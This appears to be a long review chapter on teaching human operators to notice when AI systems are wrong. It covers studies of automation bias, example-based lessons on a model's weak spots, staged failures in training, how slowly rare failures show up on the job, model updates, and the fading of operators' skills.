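There is other evidence that doctors follow bad advice. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of medical opinions from language models, summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy. Showing the clinicians a visual explanation of each recommendation did not remove the effect. The explanations were part of the display, not a course, but people often hope that both will help operators recognise a bad answer by letting them see why the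 system gave it.

*AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. But doctors and AI together were not clearly better than AI alone. A course that only made doctors more suspicious of AI could make the two perform worse together.

People sometimes follow wrong advice even when they have the information and skill to reject it. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) reports an experiment in which people followed incorrect recommendations from a machine-learning system, although they could usually do the task correctly without it. They had information indicating that the system's confidence was very low, and the expertise to understand that information. They disregarded wrong recommendations more often than right ones, so the information had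 some effect. The experiment took place online, where the researchers could not be sure that everyone was paying attention.

### Comparing people who already differ

It is easier to ask people what they know about AI and see whether those who know more use it better, but people who know more about AI also differ in other ways. They may be younger, more interested in technology or better at the task, and a survey may not measure all of these differences.

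Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published the largest survey of this kind in 2024. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People with a little background in AI were more likely than people with a lot to follow the AI's wrong advice, an error called automation bias. People with the least background tended to distrust the AI. The researchers compared this pattern with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand.

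If courses moved people along this curve, a short course might make them more trusting and a longer one more careful, which would fit what happened to the consultants. But the survey compared different people rather than tracking the same people through a course. Its measure of background was based four-fifths on experience and familiarity and one-fifth on knowledge. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both quiz questions on AI correctly, so the survey provides very little evidence about people who know the subject thoroughly.

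In *AI Makes You Smarter But None the Wiser*, Fernandes and colleagues tested how well 246 people judged their own work when they used AI to answer 20 logical-reasoning questions from the US law school admission test. The participants scored about three points higher than a comparable population without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. Those with higher AI literacy were more confident and judged their performance less accurately.

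This link between AI literacy and overconfidence is worrying for operators, because people who think they have done well have little reason to check their work. However, participants rated their own AI literacy in a questionnaire. Someone who is generally overconfident will rate both his knowledge of AI and his test performance highly, which alone could produce the link. Nobody in the study was assigned a course, so it does not show that learning about AI makes people overconfident.

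### West Point cadets and the public

A more encouraging comparison comes from the United States Military Academy at West Point, which trains future Army officers and teaches them all something about AI. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave 236 cadets the aircraft task in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

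Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, they saw a recommendation after answering and could then change their answer. For the main comparison, the researchers used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

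Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and members of the public did so in 9.0 per cent. The researchers estimated rates of about 8 per cent for cadets and about 18 per cent for the public when they counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups. Defense One (2026), a military news site, reported the result and wrote that West Point's efforts in AI education "seemed to work".

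Kahn and colleagues write that they cannot definitively prove that the training made the difference, and their analysis gives some reason to doubt that it did. Cadets scored much higher than the public on AI background, but a person's background score did not significantly predict whether they followed wrong advice. If knowledge of AI had protected the cadets, people with more of it should have made fewer of these errors, whichever group they were in.

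The cadets were also much better at the task. They were right 77 per cent of the time in the practice rounds, while the public were right 52 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing between two answers. People who are guessing have little reason to stick to their first answer when advised to change it. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. The cadets also had other reasons to try hard, since they expect to make such decisions in their careers. The public sample dates from 2022, before most people had used a language model.

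One result suggests that the cadets had learned something useful. The researchers told participants that some advisers had been extensively tested and that others were still being tested. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for the well-tested advisers as for the others, while the public hardly distinguished between them. Giving more weight to well-tested advisers is sensible, but it did not help in this experiment because the researchers had made the advice right or wrong at random, regardless of the label.

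Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice equally often, in about 45 per cent of rounds. This figure is hard to interpret. The 702 people each had five easy rounds, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, so the expected total is about 1,560 rounds with advice. The analysis includes 1,592, so it seems to count rounds in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer. Someone who then kept that correct answer would be recorded as having rejected the advice. The true rate of rejection is probably much lower, and it may differ between the groups.

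The experiment tested how people respond to wrong advice but not to a missing warning. A cadet who is good at rejecting wrong labels might still miss an aircraft that the computer failed to show.

### Knowledge, confidence, checking and errors caught

A course can change what people know, how confident they are, what they check and how many errors they catch. Gains in knowledge are easy to show, but the older experiments give little reason to expect that teaching general theory will improve the other three. For example, people who had learned the physics of an imaginary weapon passed a quiz on it, then pressed its buttons more or less by trial and error.

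Courses about AI may make people overconfident. The experiment with consultants is the best evidence because it assigned the overview at random, but it measured wrong answers and only suggests that overconfidence caused them. The surveys fit the idea that a little knowledge makes people trust AI or themselves too much, but they are too weak to establish it.

Checking the AI's advice is the least studied of the four. Most of the experiments recorded people's final answers but not whether they had compared the advice with anything. An operator may follow wrong advice because she never checked it, or because she checked and could not tell that it was wrong. Course designers need to know which happened, because she needs to get into the habit of checking in the first case and to learn how to recognize wrong advice in the second.

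In randomised trials of lessons about AI, the only clear improvement in catching errors was among people who could already do the task well, and their lesson was interactive and covered the model they were using. An employer with a limited budget would probably do better to teach operators about their own system and subject than to buy a general course. Letting them practise on the system's own mistakes may work even better. General knowledge about AI is still worth teaching when it leads operators to make a specific check.

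Stronger evidence would not be expensive to collect. Suppose a course reduced the share of wrong outputs that people accept from 18 to 8 per cent, roughly the difference between the public and the cadets. By the usual formula, the number of wrong outputs that each group would have to judge is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.18 × 0.82 + 0.08 × 0.92) ÷ (0.18 − 0.08)² ≈ 173.

That would give a trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If each person judged five wrong outputs, each group would need about 35 people, or somewhat more because one person's answers tend to be similar. The test would also have to include plenty of correct outputs, since an operator who rejects everything catches every error. An employer about to send several hundred people on a course could run such a trial by choosing at random who goes first and testing everyone before the second group starts.

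## Teaching limits with chosen examples and staged failures

Operators can learn from a leaflet how often a system fails and in which conditions. Recognising those conditions on the screen is the hardest of the six kinds of knowledge about limits to put into writing, and the other five are of little use without it. Operators can practise this if an instructor selects cases where the system fails or makes it fail on purpose.

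Operators get little of this practice in ordinary work because failures are rare and often go undiscovered. One worker took about 45 rounds to find the pattern in Marvin's errors. An instructor who already knew the pattern could have shown it to the worker in a few well-chosen cases.

### Nine examples and a written rule

In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag assume that people decide whether to rely on a machine by recalling similar cases, so each teaching example should represent a group of cases. Their program first picks the example that would prevent the most mistakes if the learner applied its lesson to every similar case, then keeps adding the next most useful one.

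The learner first answers the example question or lets the AI answer it, then sees the correct answer and the AI's. Next, the learner sees two contrasting cases that mark where the group ends, because relying on the AI is the right decision in only one of them. The learner also sees ten words typical of the group. Finally, the learner writes a rule in their own words about when to rely on the AI, and can reread it later.

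The researchers tried this on online workers who answered questions about Wikipedia passages. They sorted the passages into 11 topics and built a simulated AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. Fifty workers studied nine examples chosen by the program, 50 studied examples chosen by an older method, and 50 had no lessons. Everyone then answered 15 questions, eight of which the AI got wrong. Only the untaught workers could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, which put the taught workers at a disadvantage.

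The lessons made almost no difference overall. On a 0-to-100 scale of how closely answers matched the correct ones, workers taught with the program's examples scored 58.2 and untaught workers 57.6. The taught workers did better on questions they answered themselves (67.6 against 57.6) but worse on those they gave to the AI (50.7 against 57.8).

Many of the 50 people had learned the wrong rule. Only 25 wrote correct rules, which named a topic, for example that the AI was bad at questions about music. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad or too narrow, or that concerned the type of question. One overly broad rule said that the AI was good at "people", when it was good only at some groups of people, such as musicians. The other 11 wrote something irrelevant.

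Workers with correct rules scored 62.8 and the rest scored 53.5. Some of this difference may come from the workers themselves, since a careful reader is likely to write a better rule and answer more questions correctly. With the older method, only 14 of 50 workers found the right rules. The researchers assigned the methods at random, so comparing the methods gives better evidence that the choice and presentation of examples affect what people learn.

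### Describing the weak spots for the learner

Since half of the learners could not describe the groups for themselves, the next version of the method did it for them. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, begin by recording how people do a task alone, how the AI does it, and when people choose to use the AI's answer. A program then looks for groups of similar cases in which people make the wrong choice about whether to rely on the AI. For each group N, it calculates a gain:

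G(N) = sum over the cases in N of (loss under the person's present habit − loss under the new rule).

If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and a right answer as 0, the gain is the number of wrong answers the rule would prevent. Suppose people usually judge 100 foggy images themselves and get 65 right, while the AI gets 85 right. The rule "use the AI in fog" then has a gain of 20. If people already used the AI on those images, the gain would be zero and there would be no reason to teach the rule.

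A language model then describes each group. It reads captions of 15 cases from inside the group and five from outside, and writes a first description. The program looks for the outside case that fits the description best and the inside case that fits it worst, and the language model revises the description to exclude the first and include the second. One group contained images of empty highways at night. The first description included the highway, the night and the weather, but not the lack of cars. After the program found an outside image of a city street full of cars at night, the model added that the roads in the group were uncongested.

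The learner first reads a one-page card about the AI. In each lesson, she decides on one case and finds out whether she and the AI were right. She then sees a description of the group of cases it came from, advice on whether to use the AI for that group, the human and AI accuracy rates for the group, and a gallery of more examples. At the end, she repeats the lessons she got wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on two tasks. One was to say whether a blurred road image contained a traffic light. The other was to answer multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects with help from the language model GPT-3.5. Each group had about 50 people, and all of them read the card.

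| Who answered | Traffic lights, % right | Exam questions, % right |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| People alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| People with AI, after lessons, with advice on screen | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| People with AI, no lessons, with advice on screen | 81.4 | 69.8 |

In the traffic-light task, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 points. People who had no lessons had also read on the card that the AI was right on 90 per cent of images with more than five traffic lights but only 62 per cent of those with one to four, so the improvement came from the lessons rather than these figures.

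It is less clear which part of the lessons helped. A simpler version, which chose the groups by another method and left out the descriptions, reached 80.4 per cent. The 2.2-point difference could be due to chance. People who took the full lessons also spent less time on each image, 5.9 seconds compared with 7.8. They made fewer mistakes, but nothing suggests they checked more. They may have known sooner which images to leave to the AI.

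### Why the exam questions were different

The lessons did not help with the exam questions. People working alone scored about 20 percentage points lower than GPT-3.5, so someone who recognised one of its weak subjects often had no better answer. GPT-3.5 also gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer and sometimes expressed uncertainty, so people may already have learned from its output much of what the lessons could teach.

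In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) looked for other reasons. They first tested whether the language model's errors lacked a pattern worth teaching. They measured a group's coverage (its share of all the model's errors) and its error ratio (the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones). They counted a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning that the model was wrong at least one time in three.

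In a set of school mathematics problems sorted by curriculum topic, GPT-3.5 had five such groups, which covered 37.6 per cent of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had only one, which covered 11.2 per cent. An operator who learned that group perfectly would still have been unprepared for almost nine in ten of GPT-4o's errors. Sorting the problems another way might reveal more groups, but a better model can leave an instructor with fewer useful patterns to teach.

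The second possibility was that software described the patterns badly. Stringham and colleagues scored the descriptions from 1 to 5 for how well they matched patterns the researchers already knew. The method that Mozannar and colleagues had used scored at most 3.25, and descriptions that score 3 often leave out something important. A much simpler method was to give a language model all the wrong answers and ask what they had in common. It scored as high as 4.5, but not consistently.

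They also scored people's predictions of the AI's errors instead of their final answers, because someone may recognise a likely failure without being able to correct it. Twenty people predicted which questions the AI would get wrong, before and after lessons based on the earlier study's descriptions, and 18 predicted better afterwards. However, the participants saw the same questions both times, and there was no untaught group, so repetition may explain some of the improvement.

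People also applied the lessons where they did not fit. Their predictions improved on most subjects but got worse on four. On questions about moral scenarios, the share of correct predictions fell from 64 to 12 per cent, apparently because people matched these questions to descriptions meant for something else. The test had few questions on each subject, so the exact figures are unreliable, but they show how a vague description can mislead people.

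### Experiencing failures and hearing about them

Instructors can also make a system fail during training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this with 24 people who ran a simulated process plant. An automated aid diagnosed faults and recommended responses. Some participants saw wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that the aid could be wrong. The researchers recorded which readings participants looked at before they accepted a diagnosis.

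Participants who had experienced failures in training clearly checked more, although they still did not check everything they should have. When the aid later gave wrong advice, the people who followed it tended to be those who had checked least. The experiment does not establish that the training helped people catch more errors, which would be hard to show with so few participants and such rare failures.

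The effect of hearing about a limit may not last. Beggiato and Krems (2013) had 51 drivers complete three simulator drives over six weeks using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front. Before the first drive, some drivers read a correct account of the system's limits, some read an account that omitted the limits, and some read about problems the system did not have.

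With experience, the three groups' mental models became more alike and more accurate, but drivers tended to forget limits they had read about but never encountered. Running into a problem lowered drivers' trust only if they had not been told about it beforehand. The study measured beliefs and attitudes, so it does not show whether informed drivers checked more or detected more failures. It suggests that operators need to encounter rare limits again in practice sessions, since they may not encounter them at work for years.

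In *Drivers Don't Need to Learn All ADAS Limitations*, DeGuzman and Donmez (2022) compared lessons about the limits of advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS) with lessons about the driver's responsibility to keep watching the road. They concluded that drivers don't need to learn every limit.

This makes sense for driving because the same precaution works against most of the limits. A driver who watches the road can brake whether the system has missed a motorcycle or a faded lane marking. Many operators have no single precaution that works this broadly. A radiologist who read every scan as if she had no software would be safe from its influence but would lose most of the time it saves. She needs to know which scans to read more carefully, so she has to be taught the software's limits as well as her own responsibility.

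### From a job analysis to a debrief

Single cases suit work that arrives one item at a time, such as reading scans. An air-defence crew has to notice a failure while other things are happening, so it needs simulated scenarios that develop over time. Hawley and colleagues describe a cycle for designing them, adapted from research on decisions under stress.

Course developers start with a job analysis, from which they draw up a list of skills and then learning objectives. For each objective, they write into the scenario an event that calls for the skill. They also need a performance measure, which an observer uses to decide whether the trainee did something, and a performance standard, which the observer uses to judge whether he did it well enough. After the exercise, the instructor works out why any performance fell short and explains this in a debrief. The trainee then practises the weak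 parts again.

An office worker might use an AI agent that reads only the first part of a long document. The job analysis shows that she has to confirm the termination date of each contract, so the instructor gives the agent a contract that changes this date on its last page. The instructor measures whether she opens the last page before approving the agent's summary. The standard might be that she corrects the date within ten minutes while handling two other requests. If she misses the change, the instructor has to find out whether she forgot to check, did not know about the agent's limit, or misunderstood the page, because each mistake needs different practice.

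Cobb, Brent and colleagues (2014), in *An Alternative Front End Analysis Strategy for Complex Systems*, found that conventional job analysis concentrates on individual tasks and pays little attention to critical decisions or to how crew members coordinate. For Patriot, they recommended also analyzing the crew as a team and the expertise its members need. Such an analysis might have identified events like the order that launched a missile at the F/A-18 in 2003.

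Operators and their trainers can also say where they expect trouble. In *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019), 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators ranked eight problems by how much harm they could do to a mission. Incomplete understanding of how the system works came first, with an average score of 6.9 out of 8, while automation bias scored 3.0.

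The study does not show that automation bias is a minor problem, because people who accept a computer's advice too readily may not know that they do. The specialist warrant officers in the study, who know the system well, worried about it more than others did, though there were too few people to confirm this difference. The high score for incomplete understanding is still a reason for course developers to build scenarios around how settings, displays and the operator's own actions affect each other.

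Trainees learn most of a scenario's lessons in the debrief. Hawley and colleagues want it to be "a penetrating behavioral critique" that changes how trainees think, not just a replay of events. They observed that Army crews often went through scenarios without close supervision or useful feedback, and they distinguish this free play from the deliberate practice used in the Patriot demonstration. Without feedback, a crew that makes the right decision for a bad reason may become more confident in that reason.

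### When a surprise becomes familiar

Trainees come to recognise a scenario, and Hawley and colleagues estimate that it loses its value after about three uses. They cite no study for this number, which must depend on the scenario and how often the group sees it. By their estimate, a crew that trains once a week would need about 17 new scenarios a year (52 ÷ 3).

Instructors can reuse a scenario by changing its details. They might move the changed date to another clause, or give the agent a correct summary of a contract that looks like the earlier one. Changing only the names would not help, because the trainee could still remember to look at the last page.

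Rasmussen's warning about rehearsed abnormalities applies even when every scenario is new. If every session contains a failure, trainees learn to expect one and search until they find it. People don't keep searching like that through months of uneventful work. Some sessions should therefore contain no failure, and trainees should not know which. The instructor can also follow a familiar failure with an unfamiliar one that has the same cause. For example, a worker who has learned to check the last page of a contract might next get a long email thread whose final message the agent has not read.

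### Too narrow or too suspicious

Operators taught by example may overfit, learning the failures they were shown and little else. This may have happened in the 2021 experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, which drew its nine examples from nine of the 11 topics. When taught workers gave a question to the AI, the answers scored 51.4 on the nine topics they had practised and 43.0 on the other two. Untaught workers showed almost no such difference. But the test included few questions on the two unpractised topics, so the result could be due to chance.

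The other risk is that operators see so many failures that they stop trusting the system where it is reliable. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, 577 people worked on diagrams with an AI tool that made errors 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the time. People who saw more errors used the tool less. Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce their use significantly more than errors on hard ones, so they seem to have responded mainly to the number of errors.

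It is sensible to use an unreliable tool less, but trainees may expect too many failures at work if their course shows one in every second case and the real system fails in six cases out of a hundred. In the example of an operator with a thousand cases, a course that raised the share of unusual cases he spots from 70 to 90 per cent would add 5 right answers. If it also raised his false alarms from 10 to 20 per cent of the ordinary cases, he would lose about 12.

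General distrust is the easier of the two problems to prevent. Instructors can tell trainees the real failure rate and mix in cases that look suspicious but are correct. Learning about an AI's weak spots did not put people off using it in the traffic-light lessons of 2023, which covered both when to use the AI and when not to. Mozannar and colleagues report that people who took the lessons pressed the button to use the AI's answer on 25.5 per cent of images, compared with 16.5 per cent for untaught people.

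Overfitting is harder to prevent because no course can show trainees every kind of failure. Explaining the cause of each failure and varying the examples should help, but finding out whether they do requires a test that mixes correct outputs with failures the course left out.

### What the developer must supply

An employer can write its own scenarios, but it usually can't find out by itself where a system fails. Hawley and colleagues say that developers and users must be "brutally honest" about how reliable the automation is. For training, the developer would have to tell the employer in which conditions the system does badly, how many cases it tested in each, and what it thinks causes the failures.

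The number of cases matters because some patterns are accidents. Suppose a system is wrong on 10 per cent of cases, entirely at random, and the developer sorts the test cases into groups of five. The chance that a group contains at least two errors is

1 − 0.9⁵ − 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.08.

Among 100 such groups, about eight would seem to have an error rate of 40 per cent or more. An instructor who taught those eight as weak spots would be teaching weaknesses that don't exist. The developer should therefore confirm each pattern on new cases before anyone builds a lesson on it.

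Instructors also need real examples of each pattern, and similar cases that the system gets right, so that trainees can learn where the weak spot ends. Mozannar and colleagues point out that these cases must come from outside the system's training data, because its accuracy on that data may be misleadingly high. Each new version of the system needs a fresh check, because operators should stop looking for any fault that the developer has corrected.

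Trainees need a safe copy of the system to practise on. It should look and behave like the one they use at work, but nothing they do in it should launch a missile, change a patient's record or send an email to a customer. The instructor has to be able to insert failures and see afterwards what each trainee looked at. With a language model, it is more reliable to save a wrong output and replay it, since the model may not repeat the mistake when asked again.

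The copy may also need a way to turn the automation down. Hawley and colleagues note that people can learn a manual job by starting with simple situations, but an automated system often gives beginners the whole job at once or does it for them. They leave open whether operators must first learn to work with less automation. With an adjustable copy, an employer could train operators with and without that first step and compare the results.

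Many employers will get none of this from their supplier. They can still collect the mistakes their own operators discover and turn them into examples, though the collection will leave out every mistake nobody noticed.

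## What operators learn on the job and what they miss

Operators spend far more time using a system than taking courses about it. Whether this experience teaches them the system's weaknesses depends on how often it fails, whether they find out when it does, and how long the system stays the same.

### When experience teaches

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, asked when to trust an experienced person's intuition. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgements go wrong, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders and others whose judgements were often very good. They expected to disagree but agreed on two conditions. The work must have regular patterns, so that cues a person can observe go with particular outcomes. The person must also have long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

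Nurses who care for sick newborns can meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test showed it, although at first they couldn't explain how. Stock pickers do not meet the first condition, because the price already reflects any public sign that a share will rise, so more years of practice will make them more confident without making them better at picking shares.

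Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues but did not wash his hands between patients, so he made his predictions come true by infecting them.

Operators of AI systems can get a milder form of misleading feedback. Suppose software flags suspicious insurance claims, and the operator sends only those claims to an investigator. He hears about every fraud the software caught but not the ones it missed, so the software will seem better to him the longer he does the job.

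A person can also be an expert at one part of a job and a beginner at another. Kahneman and Klein mention auditors who check accounts well but may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. They add that people can't use their confidence to tell which of their judgements are skilled. A radiologist who has read scans for twenty years may therefore be as sure of her opinion of the tumour-marking software as she is of her own readings, even if she has rarely found out when the software was wrong.

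### How long it takes to meet a rare failure

Suppose a certain condition arises in 1 of 200 cases, and the system fails in 40 per cent of them. The chance that any one case contains this failure is 0.005 × 0.4 = 0.002. The chance of meeting at least one failure in n cases is

1 − 0.998ⁿ,

which reaches 95 per cent at about 1,500 cases. An operator who handles 20 cases a day needs 75 working days. If she learns the outcome of only a tenth of her cases, she needs ten times as long, or about three years.

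An operator can rarely recognise a pattern from one failure. To be 95 per cent sure of seeing three, she needs about 3,150 cases, which takes nearly eight months if she gets feedback on every case and more than six years if she gets it on a tenth of them. She meets the condition about every ten working days, and the system gets it right 60 per cent of the time. There is therefore a 36 per cent chance that it will be right the first two times, which may convince her that it handles the condition well.

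Luck also makes a large difference. Half of all operators will have met the failure after about 350 cases, but one in twenty still won't have met it after 1,500. Two colleagues who have handled the same number of cases can therefore hold opposite opinions of the system, each based on what they have seen. Their experiences will differ even more if the condition comes in runs, such as a week of fog while one colleague is on holiday.

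A run of successes at work, as in testing, doesn't prove that a system is reliable. An operator who has seen 300 cases without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of about 1 per cent (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), which at 20 cases a day is about one failure per working week. The rate could be higher if the operator failed to notice some failures.

Kahneman and Klein say loan officers have a similar problem. Few borrowers default, so defaulters are hard to identify, and statistical formulas have largely taken over the job. Keeping count is also better than relying on memory for finding an AI system's rare failures.

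### What people infer from a few answers

Operators form an opinion long before they have seen 1,500 cases. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people form opinions of language models. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task.

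For most random pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change people's estimate of whether it would get the other right. When their estimate did change, they seemed to generalise much as they would about a person. For example, after seeing Llama-2 calculate an economic quantity correctly, people became more confident that it could do a basic sum, which it then got wrong. It also kept track of the players' positions in a football match but failed on an almost identical question.

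This way of generalising can make a more capable model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. A user soon learns to give the first model only arithmetic, and all the answers he gets are correct. He sees the second model solve a multivariable problem and trusts it with all three subjects. If he asks equal numbers of questions in each, a third of the answers will be wrong.

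The researchers then compared eight real models by how well people's expectations matched what each could do. GPT-4, the most capable, had the best match when trusting a wrong answer counted the same as rejecting a right one (0.569, compared with 0.466 for the lowest). But GPT-4 had the worst match for a cautious user who relies on a model only when at least 99 per cent sure it will answer correctly.

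The second result is weak. The eight scores for cautious users all lay between 0.379 and 0.392, and the researchers estimated people's beliefs with a small language model trained on the survey rather than asking people about each model. Participants also saw only one earlier answer, whereas an operator sees hundreds, and all the models date from 2023 or earlier. The finding that people carry over expectations between questions they see as related is better supported because it comes directly from the survey.

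People may generalise differently once they have used a tool for a while. People who worked on diagrams with an error-prone AI tool did not react significantly more to errors on easy tasks than to errors on hard ones. If they had judged the tool as they would a colleague, the errors on easy tasks should have alarmed them more.

### When the system changes

An operator who learns where a system fails may lose the benefit of that knowledge when the developer updates the system. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* describes an experiment in which people worked with an AI adviser for 150 rounds. After 75 rounds, the researchers replaced it with a version that was right 85 per cent of the time instead of 80. People and AI together did better than before if the new version made no new kinds of mistake, but worse if it did, even though the AI was more accurate. The results of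 the teams that did worse levelled off again after a period of disruption, so people did eventually learn the new pattern.

An update that makes an AI system more accurate can make the operator and the system together less accurate. Suppose the old version is wrong in 20 of 100 cases, and the operator knows exactly which. She decides those 20 herself, gets 17 right, and accepts the other 80 answers, for a total of 97. The new version is wrong in only 15 cases, but 10 of them are among the 80 she has learned to accept. If she goes on working as before, she gets 17 + 70 = 87 right, ten fewer than with the old version, even though the AI alone is right in five more cases.

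Developers can reduce the problem by penalising new mistakes more heavily when they retrain a model. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) reports that earlier work showed this reduces accuracy somewhat, so developers have to choose how much of the improvement to give up. The paper describes an attempt to improve this trade-off by fitting the update to each user, since a new mistake matters only to people whose cases include it. Fitting updates to each user would be difficult for a company that supplies one language model to millions of people.

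Frequent updates also leave operators less time to learn. If the supplier replaces the model every three months, the operator who needs 75 working days (15 weeks) to be fairly sure of seeing one failure may have to start again before she sees it.

### Skills that fade

Operators may also lose some of the ability they need to judge the system's work. Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes away the practice they need to step in. She observed that stepping in takes both manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to work out what is wrong. An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target.

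*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested both kinds of skill in 16 airline pilots. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, most of it in highly automated aircraft. They flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. About every two minutes, a researcher asked whether they were thinking about the flight or something else.

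Most of the pilots could still control the aircraft by hand, even though only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the display that shows how to steer turned off. They had more trouble navigating without the flight computer, and only one did so without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point where they had to break off the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading.

The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the automatic warnings. The pilots nearly always remarked that something was wrong, but many did not find out what. When one altimeter gave a false reading, five pilots did not compare it with the others and strayed from their assigned altitude. When the researchers blocked the system that measures airspeed, 15 of the 16 pilots followed the false reading until they got a warning that the aircraft was close to stalling. Student pilots learn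 about blocked airspeed instruments, so having learned the cause of a fault does not ensure that a pilot will recognise it in time.

Casner and colleagues tested the pilots only once and had no record of their earlier performance, so the study can't show how much skill they had lost. The acting copilot also had orders not to point out problems, which a real one would have done. In a 1971 study that did have a baseline, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to a set standard, stopped them from flying for four months, and tested them again. The pilots' control of the aircraft had held up well, but their memory for procedures and other cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly. Together, the two studies make it likely that cognitive skills fade sooner than manual ones. This is a particular concern with AI, which mostly takes over cognitive work.

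Watching the automation closely might preserve these skills. In the simulator, pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had stopped following the flight when the automation was on, and so were out of practice. But easily distracted pilots might make more errors for that reason alone.

### Endoscopists without their software

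The best-known evidence on AI and lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Some doctors use software that marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines how doctors who regularly used such software performed without it. The data came from four centres in Poland between September 2021 and March 2022 (Reiss, *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*). The centres introduced the software in late 2021.

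Before then, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without the software. HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points for this six-point fall, so the true effect could be small or very large.

The researchers compared two periods and did not assign doctors to use the software or not, so another change at the centres could explain the fall. Patients' age and sex matter a great deal. The odds of finding an adenoma, for example, were 3.6 times as high in patients of 60 or over as in younger ones. The analysis adjusted for both, but it could not adjust for every difference between the periods. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding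 that AI alone caused the decline.

Even if the software did cause it, the doctors may not have lost any skill. A few months of use seems too short a time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have got used to the software directing their attention, and searched less carefully without it. This matters to an employer, because a habit might be quicker to reverse than a loss of skill. There is also evidence against a loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's results a "reassuring signal" about the same kind of software.

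### Skills that never form

The pilots and doctors had learned their jobs before the automation arrived. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people who learn something new with AI available from the start. They gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

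The programmers with AI averaged 50 per cent, and those without it averaged 67 per cent, according to InfoQ (2026). The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group was about two minutes faster, though that difference could be due to chance. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, the skill that a supervisor of AI-written code needs most. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to resolve them, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one.

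How people used the assistant seemed to matter as much as whether they had it. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then left the code to it | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
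| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The groups are tiny, and people chose their own pattern. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with, so telling everyone to ask such questions might not raise their scores to 65 per cent.

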